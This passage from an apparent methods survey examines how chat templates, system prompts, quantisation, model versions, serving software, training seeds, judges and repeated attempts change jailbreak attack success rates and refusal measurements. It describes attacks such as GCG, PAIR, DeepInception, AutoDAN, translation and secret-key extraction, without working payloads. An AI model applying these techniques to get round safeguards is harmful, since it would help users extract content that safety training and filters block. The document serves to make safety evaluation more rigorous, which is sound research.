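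The paper is inconsistent about which filter produced the 85%. Its results table lists the strict filter for that set-up, but the text says it used the standard GCG filter. If the text is right, the eight-point difference combines the effects of two changes. This probably matters little, because changing the filter alone moved the ASR by one point.

Leaving out the system prompt lowered the ASR substantially, although many people would expect a system prompt to make a model safer. Beyer and colleagues use this result to argue for following the developer's instructions on when to include one. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, and it covers only one attack on one model, so it doesn't show how omitting the system prompt would affect other attacks or models.

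### Text that no user could type

GCG works on tokens, so it can find sequences that no typed text would produce. For example, if a tokeniser has separate tokens for "in", "put" and "input", an attack might choose "in" followed by "put". This reads as "input", but when a user types that word, the tokeniser produces the single token. The model then receives a different sequence, and the attack may stop working.

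The usual check converts the attack's tokens to text and back, and rejects them if they change. Older tools check only the text that the attack adds, so they miss cases where the end of the request merges with the start of that text, or where that text merges with the template. *AdversariaLLM* tokenises the whole conversation at once, so it catches these cases too.

Its audit covered 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts. The new check rejected 56.4% of the candidates and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is about four of the 250 candidates in an average run, and the extra rejections affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed nanoGCG's check were unreachable.

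A flaw that affects 94% of runs may change a smaller share of results. With many-trial scoring, an invalid candidate inflates the ASR only if no valid candidate succeeds on the same request. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, the looser filter raised the ASR by one point, although a test on 100 prompts could easily miss a ten-point shift. The risk is more direct with single-trial scoring because the result depends on one final prompt, which may be invalid.

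How much this matters also depends on the threat model. A company that offers a model over the internet accepts only text, so a token sequence that no text can produce poses no danger there. Someone who downloads an open model can feed it any tokens. For attacks on hosted models, Beyer and colleagues recommend that the software ensure every candidate is text a user could submit. They found that the widely used code in nanoGCG and HarmBench often fails to remove control tokens and other impossible inputs.

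### No agreement on the system prompt

Papers on the same model often use different system prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran Llama 2 without one. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) followed the set-up of an earlier defence paper and ran it with a long prompt instructing the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. *ASGuard* (2025) gave all its models the same short prompt, "You are a helpful AI assistant."

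Using the same system prompt for every model makes the comparison look fair, but that prompt may suit some models better than others. A developer's recommended prompt is closer to real use, but it differs from model to model and may contain safety instructions, so researchers measure the model and its instructions together. Either choice is defensible, but a paper that uses one shouldn't copy baseline scores from a paper that uses the other.

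The choice of system prompt matters especially for defences that involve retraining. *AdversariaLLM* points out that a model trained to resist attacks under one system prompt may look robust and overcautious with that prompt, but less robust and less overcautious with another. Testing the model under several prompts would show how much the defence depends on the wording.

### Refusals without any attack

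The experiments above tested small open models with GCG, a white-box attack, which needs access to the model's internal workings. Most users type ordinary requests, often to much larger models on a company's servers. This leaves open whether templates and system prompts matter there too.

Budathoki and colleagues mainly study how learning from a larger model affects a small model's safety, but they also tested three unmodified small models with their chat templates and with a plain format that had the headings "Instruction" and "Response" and no control tokens. One test used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 plain harmful requests. The other used 1,600 prompts based on HarmBench, for which a language model wrote five versions of each of 320 requests. The figures are the percentage of harmful answers.

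| Model | SORRY-Bench, chat template | SORRY-Bench, plain format | HarmBench versions, chat template | HarmBench versions, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 35.2 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36.3 | 44.9 | 17.7 | 33.9 |

All three models gave more harmful answers without their usual chat template. On SORRY-Bench, the increase was eight to nine points for Llama and Qwen, which is statistically significant on an unpaired test, and four points for Gemma, which is not. On the HarmBench versions, the increase is significant for all three models, even if each group of five related prompts counts as one prompt.

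Partial mistakes had less predictable effects. Removing only the markers for the user's and assistant's roles raised Qwen's rate on the HarmBench versions from 17.7% to 48.8%, but sending the request with no template raised it only to 32.1%. For Gemma, sending the request with no template gave 14.5%, only three points above the rate with the correct template. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to scores from a paper that used the wrong template.

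For larger models, the best evidence on system prompts comes from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 36 questions about protein design, sending each question five times with each of four system prompts. A third of the questions were harmless, and the rest involved dangerous organisms or toxins to varying degrees. The table gives the percentage of answers that were refusals.

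| Model | No system prompt | Model is a researcher who weighs dual-use risks | User is an approved researcher | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

The largest change came from telling the models to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro went from never refusing to refusing more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the ranking of the two models depends on the system prompt. But this prompt directly requests the behaviour that the test measures, so its large effect is not a reason to expect similar swings from the neutral system prompts that most papers use.

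Under the other three prompts, the rates changed much less. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from 15.0% to 4.4%. The p-value for that drop would be below 0.001 if the answers were independent, but about 0.13 if the model always treated a question the same way.

More specific wording can have unexpected effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the 12 harmless questions 41.7% of the time without a system prompt and 61.7% of the time with one that described the user as an approved researcher. Weidener and colleagues say the confidence intervals for these two rates don't overlap, but they do, since the first extends up to 54.3% and the second down to 49.0%.

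This is weak evidence by itself because there are so few questions, but *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in a different setting. Prefixes that invoked a legal authority increased refusals by Llama, Gemma and Apertus models in all three languages tested. The paper compared each prompt with and without the prefix, using the exact McNemar test.

The stability of the two Claude models may have little to do with how they respond to system prompts. Weidener and colleagues report that most of the models' refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured filter blocks and model refusals separately for a later model, Claude Opus 5, on 1,319 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter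 accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent overrefusal. An evaluator who reports only the total can't tell whether a new system prompt had no influence on the model or the filter prevented it from having any.

Other parts of the input can matter as much as the system prompt. Some models, including Qwen3, have a chat template setting that makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), turning this setting on raised the share of unsafe answers to plain AdvBench requests from 1.0% to 2.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 0.2% to 25.0% for Pangu-Embedded-7B. If a paper names only the model, readers can't tell which of the two Pangu figures to compare with their own.

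*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the open answers while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones.

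### What a paper should report

Weidener and colleagues set a good example by printing their main system prompt in full and explaining how they passed it to each provider. For templates and tokenisation, a paper should give:

- the source and version of the chat template, with the complete input for one harmless request, including every control token and space;
- the exact system prompt, or a statement that there was none, along with any default text that the template adds;
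- the date in the template, if it inserts one, and whether it stayed fixed throughout the experiment;
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on;
- the token numbers of the full input for every scored answer, in a data file;
- for attacks that aim at a target phrase, the tokens of that phrase, and confirmation that they line up with how the model normally begins an answer;
- the rule for rejecting invalid token sequences, and whether it checks the whole conversation or only the text that the attack adds;
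- the ASR after converting each successful attack to plain text and sending it through the normal template again;
- for hosted models, separate counts of requests that the provider's filter blocked and requests that the model refused;
- the result for each prompt under each set-up.

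## How much do quantisation, model version and software change the result?

Two teams can send identical tokens to "Llama 3.1 8B" and still be testing different models. One may run Meta's original weights while the other runs a compressed copy that a third party uploaded. If they use a hosted model, neither team can see exactly which version answered. These differences can shift an attack success rate (ASR) by anywhere from zero to tens of percentage points, and the number of bits per weight predicts the size of the shift poorly.

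### What rounding does to a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small model has billions of them. Developers usually release them with 16 bits each. Quantised copies typically use eight or four, so that the model fits on a cheaper processor. Four bits can represent only sixteen values. The simplest method takes a small group of weights, spaces $2^b$ values evenly between the smallest and the largest, and moves each weight to the nearest one:

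$$\hat w = w_{\min} + s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^b-1}$$

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75. With four bits, the spacing $s$ is 1.5/15 = 0.1, so the permitted values are −0.75, −0.65 and so on up to 0.75.

| Original weight | Rounded to 4 bits | Error | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.35 | +0.03 | 2 |
| −0.28 | −0.25 | +0.03 | 1 |
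| 0.11 | 0.15 | +0.04 | 3 |
| −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 |

The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. In this example the original weights give 0.65 and the rounded ones 0.85. With eight bits the spacing is 17 times finer, and the total could change by at most about 0.02.

Many of these rounding errors cancel across a whole model, and a 4-bit copy usually does nearly as well as the original on tests of ability. Refusal may be more sensitive. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. If a model is almost equally likely to begin with "I can't" and with "Sure", a tiny change can determine which it produces, and the rest of the answer usually follows from that opening. The change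 could lead the model to refuse or to comply, so rounding doesn't necessarily make it less safe.

### How often papers identify the model

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined how well researchers describe the models they test. It reviewed 72 papers about language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers per paper. Fifty-three papers gave too little detail to identify the model precisely, and another nine had this problem for only some of their models. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem.

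A paper counts among the 53 if it omits even one required detail, such as the snapshot, the quantisation level or the commit (the exact version of the files in an online repository). A paper that omits only the quantisation level therefore counts the same as one that identifies its model only as "GPT-4". The 72 papers also include work on finding and repairing software bugs, so the figure doesn't describe safety testing alone.

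Researchers who try to avoid this problem can still run into it. The model list in Evertz and colleagues' appendix includes Llama 2 7B twice, with different files each time, and omits CodeLlama 7B, which they also tested, so readers have to work out which files belong to which model.

### A secret key and sixteen attacks

To test whether the missing details matter, Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the answer, so the test needs no judge. They planned 1,000 attempts per model version, spread evenly over 16 kinds of attack, with the randomness of the answers set close to zero.

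The quantised models came from Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models from its own library, and TheBloke, a Hugging Face account that publishes quantised files. The paper calls both inference engines, but TheBloke only supplies files. The table shows the percentage of attempts that extracted the key.

| Model and source | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Not quantised |
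|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5 | 41.0 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9 | 17.4 | 29.6 | 25.5 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3 | 22.6 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 21.2 |

A paper that reports "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" could be describing a model that leaks the key in 15.5% of attempts or one that leaks it in 58.2%. The 58.2% figure may come from fewer attempts than planned, because all seven published percentages in that row correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 98. A gap of 43 points is still far too large to be chance, even with 98 attempts.

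Using fewer bits doesn't consistently make the models more vulnerable. Evertz and colleagues observe that 2-bit and 3-bit models appear more vulnerable, and this holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1. But Ollama's Llama 2 leaked least at two bits, and TheBloke's version leaked most at four. Rounding to two bits can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which doesn't contain the key, so a low score at two bits may not mean that the model resisted the attack.

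Some of the gaps probably have little to do with rounding. TheBloke's 8-bit CodeLlama leaked the key more than three times as often as the unquantised version, while Ollama's 8-bit copy leaked it slightly less often than Ollama's unquantised copy. Eight-bit rounding errors are small, so the files or the software probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the chat template. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it would be wrong to cite the table as a measurement of quantisation alone. Whatever the cause, anyone trying to reproduce a result needs to know the source of the file.

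It also doesn't measure harmful answers. Keeping a secret means obeying the system prompt, whereas refusing to explain how to make a weapon depends mainly on safety training, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Snapshots of hosted models

Evertz and colleagues ran the same test on ten snapshots of OpenAI models. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attempts and the January 2024 snapshot in 16.1%, more than three times as often under the same product name. The other models varied much less between snapshots. GPT-4's two snapshots leaked the key in 9.6% and 8.1% of attempts, and the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots in 1.8% to 2.3%. These differences are compatible with chance. GPT-4o's three snapshots leaked it in 0.1% to 1.0% of attempts.

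They also repeated an earlier study that used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts. One version detected 82% of the hateful posts and another only 41%, apparently because the second version had a higher threshold for classifying a post as hateful. The comparison included the original GPT-4, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, so the versions weren't quite snapshots of one model. A reader who knows only that a study used "GPT-4" could easily mix up these models in the same way, though they probably wouldn't choose one released after the original study.

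### The 14-point effect of 8-bit weights

Beyer and colleagues list quantisation among the details that change the ASR of GCG. They write that an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B had a 14% lower ASR. This is the difference in percentage points between the 8-bit model's 71% and the 85% scored by a 16-bit model with a different chat template. With the same template and filter as the 8-bit model, the 16-bit model scored 77%, so the like-for-like drop is six points.

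With 100 prompts per score, the drop in attack success from 77% at 16 bits to 71% at eight bits is not statistically significant (unpaired z-test, p ≈ 0.33). Pairing the prompts would hardly help, because the exact McNemar test would give a significant result only if all 23 requests on which the attack failed at 16 bits were also among the 29 on which it failed at eight bits. An unpaired test would need about 830 prompts per version to detect a real drop from 77% to 71% with 80% power.

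This experiment doesn't show that 8-bit weights change the ASR, although it doesn't rule out a moderate effect either. The recommendation to document quantisation is still good, but it needs better evidence.

### Studies designed to measure quantisation

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested four quantisation methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. AWQ rescales weights before rounding to protect the important ones. QUIK leaves some of the most influential values unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM replace each small group of weights with the closest entry in a list of stored patterns. The researchers built OpenSafetyMini, a benchmark of 1,067 difficult questions, and used another language model to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

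| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4 bits, QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2 bits, QUIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

Readers can infer very little about the safety of a quantised Llama or Mistral model from the number of bits alone. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. On Llama, 2-bit AQLM was about as safe as 4-bit AWQ and clearly safer than 4-bit QUIP#.

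Five people trained in linguistics also labelled the answers of some Llama versions. They rated 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, 7.8% for the 4-bit QUIK version and 13.5% for the 2-bit QUIP# version. The QUIP# version also produced gibberish or repetition in 6.3% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the original, so its overall quality had fallen too.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) covered more methods and languages. It tested three models with seven or eight billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the disputed comparison above. FP8 and LLM.int8() use eight bits and set part of the rounding scale while the model runs. SmoothQuant also uses eight bits but fixes the scale beforehand. GPTQ and AWQ use four bits. The first two columns give the ASR on two sets of English prompts,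 where lower is better. The other three give the share of safe answers on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Llama 3.1 8B | HEx-PHI, ASR | Do-Not-Answer, ASR | English, safe | Korean, safe | Arabic, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 9.7 | 6.1 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| FP8 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 82.3 | 14.6 | 30.4 |
| LLM.int8() | 8.7 | 5.6 | 83.1 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| SmoothQuant | 10.3 | 6.2 | 82.2 | 13.0 | 26.5 |
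| GPTQ | 11.0 | 6.7 | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| AWQ | 9.0 | 6.0 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |

In English, none of the 8-bit versions' scores changed by more than about a point. This makes a true six-point effect in the GCG experiment less likely, though quantisation may affect results for plain requests and optimised attacks differently. The 4-bit versions' scores fell more, particularly in Korean and Arabic, where GPTQ halved the share of safe answers. Some of that drop may come from nonsense rather than harmful advice, because the scoring put invalid answers in a separate category.

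Nonsense answers caused a more obvious problem with Gemma 7B. SmoothQuant broke the model, which then gave only invalid or irrelevant answers. The automatic classifiers still scored its ASR as 100% on both English sets, whereas in the secret-key test the same model would have looked perfectly safe. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the fault and excluded that version from their later analysis, but a researcher who looked only at the scores might have reported a catastrophic loss of safety.

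In both studies, 4-bit results depended on the method and the model, but the details differ even where the studies overlap. With AWQ on Llama 3.1 8B, Kharinaev and colleagues found 3.6 points fewer safe answers, while Al Hakim and colleagues found a slightly lower ASR on both English sets and a drop of 2.6 points in the English part of MultiJail. These findings don't contradict each other, because the prompts and judges differed, but they mean that a correction factor from one study wouldn't carry over to another.

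Both studies also used SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, and their results suggest that it shouldn't be used to check refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues included a Llama whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original, although people rated 37% of its written answers unsafe. In the other study, GPTQ cut Llama's SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7% but raised its ASR on Do-Not-Answer by only 0.6 points.

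General ability is also an unreliable check on whether quantisation has made a model less safe. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, of the models tested with 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5 7B best kept its accuracy on one medical exam but had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests.

### Why the direction is hard to predict

The studies so far compared an original model with its quantised copies, so they couldn't show whether refusal changed because of the particular rounding errors or would have changed after any disturbance of the same size. Kaya separated these two explanations in an experiment on three models with three to four billion weights each, and registered the main tests in advance.

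In one test, the experimenter wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful content for 24.2% of the 562 requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. In the other test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a prewritten opening. The 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test. Quantisation therefore made Qwen2.5 3B less safe and Llama 3.2 3B apparently safer, although the quantised Llama also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

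Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors of the two affected models, which kept the errors' size but destroyed their pattern. The shuffled errors moved individual results by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was almost zero. Reversing the sign of every original error reversed the shift in behaviour, and scaling the errors up or down changed the shift roughly in proportion. So the shifts came from the specific pattern of errors in each quantised copy. A different quantiser produces a different pattern, and Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, changed neither model's behaviour.

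The 8-bit copies served as a control. Their predictions on ordinary text were almost the same as the original models', yet at most 35% of their answers matched the originals token for token. The judge's verdict changed for between 3% and 10% of the prompts, depending on the model. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most about one percentage point. Individual prompts that appear to "break" after quantisation may therefore be noise. It is more useful to compare the change in the overall rate with the change that an 8-bit copy produces.

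The study covers only small models, and its human and judge labels again disagree. Qwen2.5's shift was 19.4 points by human labels (interval 6 to 33) but 6.2 by the judge's. Still, the study explains why earlier studies disagreed about the direction of the effect, and it gives a practical reason to test the exact copy that users will run.

Some inference engines compress the KV cache as well as the weights. This cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens while a model writes an answer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how many of a model's original refusals disappeared as the cache lost precision. DeepSeek-7B lost none at five bits or more, 5.9% at four and 64.7% at three, though these percentages seem to come from only 17 refusals. The threshold varied across nine models, and the paper found no setting that was safe for all of them. A paper can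 therefore report 16-bit weights accurately even if it tested the model with a heavily compressed cache.

### The same weights in different software

Even without quantisation, the same weights can give different answers, because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Software changes the order of its calculations depending on the hardware and the batch size (the number of prompts it processes at once), so greedy decoding is repeatable only if both stay the same. When Kaya regenerated 100 answers per model on an unchanged set-up, every token matched for the two models checked.

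*AdversariaLLM*, the toolbox for safety testing, found a larger discrepancy in the standard Hugging Face function for generating answers. When prompts in a batch have different lengths, the software has to pad the shorter ones. With the standard function, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's batched answers matched its answers to the same prompts run one at a time, compared with 71% with the toolbox's own code. The paper says the standard function's discrepancy is much larger than rounding should cause, which suggests a fault in how the function handles such batches.

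The size of the problem varies by model. Averaged over six models, the standard function's answers matched the one-at-a-time answers for the first 22 tokens, and the toolbox's matched for about 55. For Microsoft's Phi-3, the toolbox's answers matched for slightly fewer tokens than the standard function's. For R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, the standard function's answers matched for an average of 0.45 tokens, compared with 110 for the toolbox's. Batching could therefore distort a test of a defence more than a test of the undefended model.

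*AdversariaLLM* doesn't report how much batching alone changes the ASR. If the differences behave like those in Kaya's 8-bit copies, they mostly add noise to individual results without changing the average. A fault that affects some models more than others could also bias the comparison. Comparing scores for a few dozen prompts run both singly and in batches would take little work and would reveal a large bias.

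### Who is serving the model?

Many researchers don't run open models themselves but pay a company to do it. The provider may quantise the model to save money, or alter it in other ways, without telling its customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this from the answers alone. They collect answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then measure how similar the texts are within each collection and between the two:

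$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the provider, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $k$ measures how similar two texts are. If both sources produce answers with the same probabilities, the result differs from zero only by chance. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time.

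In summer 2024, a statistical test was applied to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, chance alone would explain one or two. The test detects any change in the answers, including harmless ones, so the result doesn't show that the eleven were less safe. But it does mean that the model name a provider lists is weak evidence of what a safety test measured. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a later study of this market, also treats the provider's infrastructure as something to measure, and doesn't claim that every provider runs the same weights.

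### One training recipe, several safety scores

A paper on a new defence often retrains a model and tests the result once. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how repeatable such a result is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. They fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They tested 150 models, including versions saved during training and models from some extra experiments, on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

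Fine-tuning on the human-written answers made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. The models also sampled their answers at random, but with 440 prompts this would typically spread five results over less than five percentage points. Differences in training probably account for much of the rest, although this was the widest of many spreads, so the sampling noise may have been unusually large.

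Repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. Making sampling more random raised the average compliance of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. The Llama ranges overlapped, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reached the opposite conclusion about those models.

If two defences are compared by training one model with each, a new seed might reverse a five-point difference between them, and testing more prompts wouldn't help. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. That advice suits small models, but training five copies of a large one may be too expensive, and the paper doesn't show whether large models vary as much between seeds.

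The provider of a hosted model can affect both the model and the benchmark. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the same data, it became safer instead of less safe, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards to its fine-tuning service. Partway through the test, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench prompts on that subject. The researchers dropped those prompts and finished some of the experiments with the remaining 430.

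*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that the choice of benchmark and judge can also change the conclusion. Repeated training runs therefore make the result more reliable only on one particular test.

### What a paper should report

Beyer and colleagues state that they ran their models in a 16-bit format with version 4.47.1 of Hugging Face's software, which takes one line. *AdversariaLLM* makes its users choose a precision explicitly, so nobody can leave it at an unknown default. Together with the recommendations of Evertz and colleagues, the evidence above supports reporting:

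- for an open model, the repository and commit of the exact files, and who produced them if it wasn't the developer;
- for a hosted model, the full snapshot name, the provider, the dates of the test, and whether the researchers used the programming interface or the website;
- the precision of the weights, the quantisation method and its settings, or a statement that the provider doesn't disclose them;
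- the precision of the KV cache;
- the inference engine and its version, the hardware and the batch size;
- the decoding settings, including the maximum answer length;
- for a retrained model, the training settings, the number of seeds and the score for each;
- for a claim about quantisation, the prompt-by-prompt results of the original, the quantised copy and an 8-bit control;
- the share of answers that were nonsense, separately from the safe and harmful ones.

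## How do judges and repeated attempts change the score?

Two teams can send identical prompts to the same copy of a model and still report very different attack success rates (ASRs). One may count any answer without a refusal as a success, while the other counts only specific, convincing help. One may also ask each question once and the other a hundred times. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of both choices using eight attacks, three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) and the 50 AdvBench requests from the PAIR paper.

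### Eight attacks, three judges

Their first judge was keyword matching, which looks only for stock refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, following the StrongREJECT rubric, a set of written scoring instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The combined score is

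$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it fails.

The table gives each attack's ASR over all 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting by the tested model | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
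| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (a fictional frame) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| AutoDAN (a genetic search) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Example dialogues | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Translation is the best attack under keyword matching and the worst under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that a scoring model had selected for the classifier, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone do harm.

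No judge is consistently the strictest. The classifier gave DeepInception no successes, while the rubric gave it 56. Keyword matching can also miss successes. The rubric judge counted all 50 persuasion requests to Vicuna as successes, including four for which every answer contained a refusal phrase.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, some attacks produced several answers per request, and the judges handled these differently. Keyword matching counted a success in any answer, the classifier scored only one answer picked by a separate model, and the rubric judge used the highest score. Nobody checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting, and the same Qwen3-30B also helped to run PAIR and the persuasion attack, which could favour those attacks. The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment or test for statistical significance. Chance can't explain a 93-point gap, but it could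 explain the difference between rewriting, at 22.7%, and PAIR, at 20.7%.

### What repeated attempts do

A second experiment kept the rubric judge but changed the number and arrangement of attempts. On Vicuna, rewriting had originally scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. But rewriting had run five separate searches, with up to 25 answers from the tested model, while DeepInception had received one answer per request. When each attack could submit at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%.

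An unpaired z-test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the first gap and a far smaller one for the second, so the choice of 50 requests is unlikely to explain either gap. A repeat run could still give different numbers. The change also reduced the number of starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the number of answers may not be the only reason for the reversal.

The basic effect of extra attempts is simple to calculate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

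$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one of 90 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 would therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% when measured on one attempt and about 60% when measured over 90.

Requests differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts raise the success rate more slowly than if all requests were equally hard. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt with DeepInception, at least one of five attempts should have succeeded for 85% of them, but the measured figure was 66%. Some requests probably succeed on nearly every attempt and others almost never, though the 32% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 answers.

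Two hypothetical models, each with an expected single-trial ASR of 20%, illustrate how much repeated attempts can change the score. The first always answers the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest. The second has a 20% chance of answering any request on each attempt. After 49 attempts per request, the first model's ASR is still 20%, while the second's is almost 100%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison that gave one attack many more attempts than the other. An earlier paper had reported that its attack, which varies the settings for generating answers, reached an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But the new attack's score used the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG's used only one. A fairer test would have sampled answers to 392 of the 500 candidate prompts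 that GCG generated.

The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* tested an attack that randomly alters letters and another that uses a model trained to write attack text. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the random attack was less successful on a single attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth attempt.

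Testing a thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so the same paper proposes a way to predict the result from a smaller number $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

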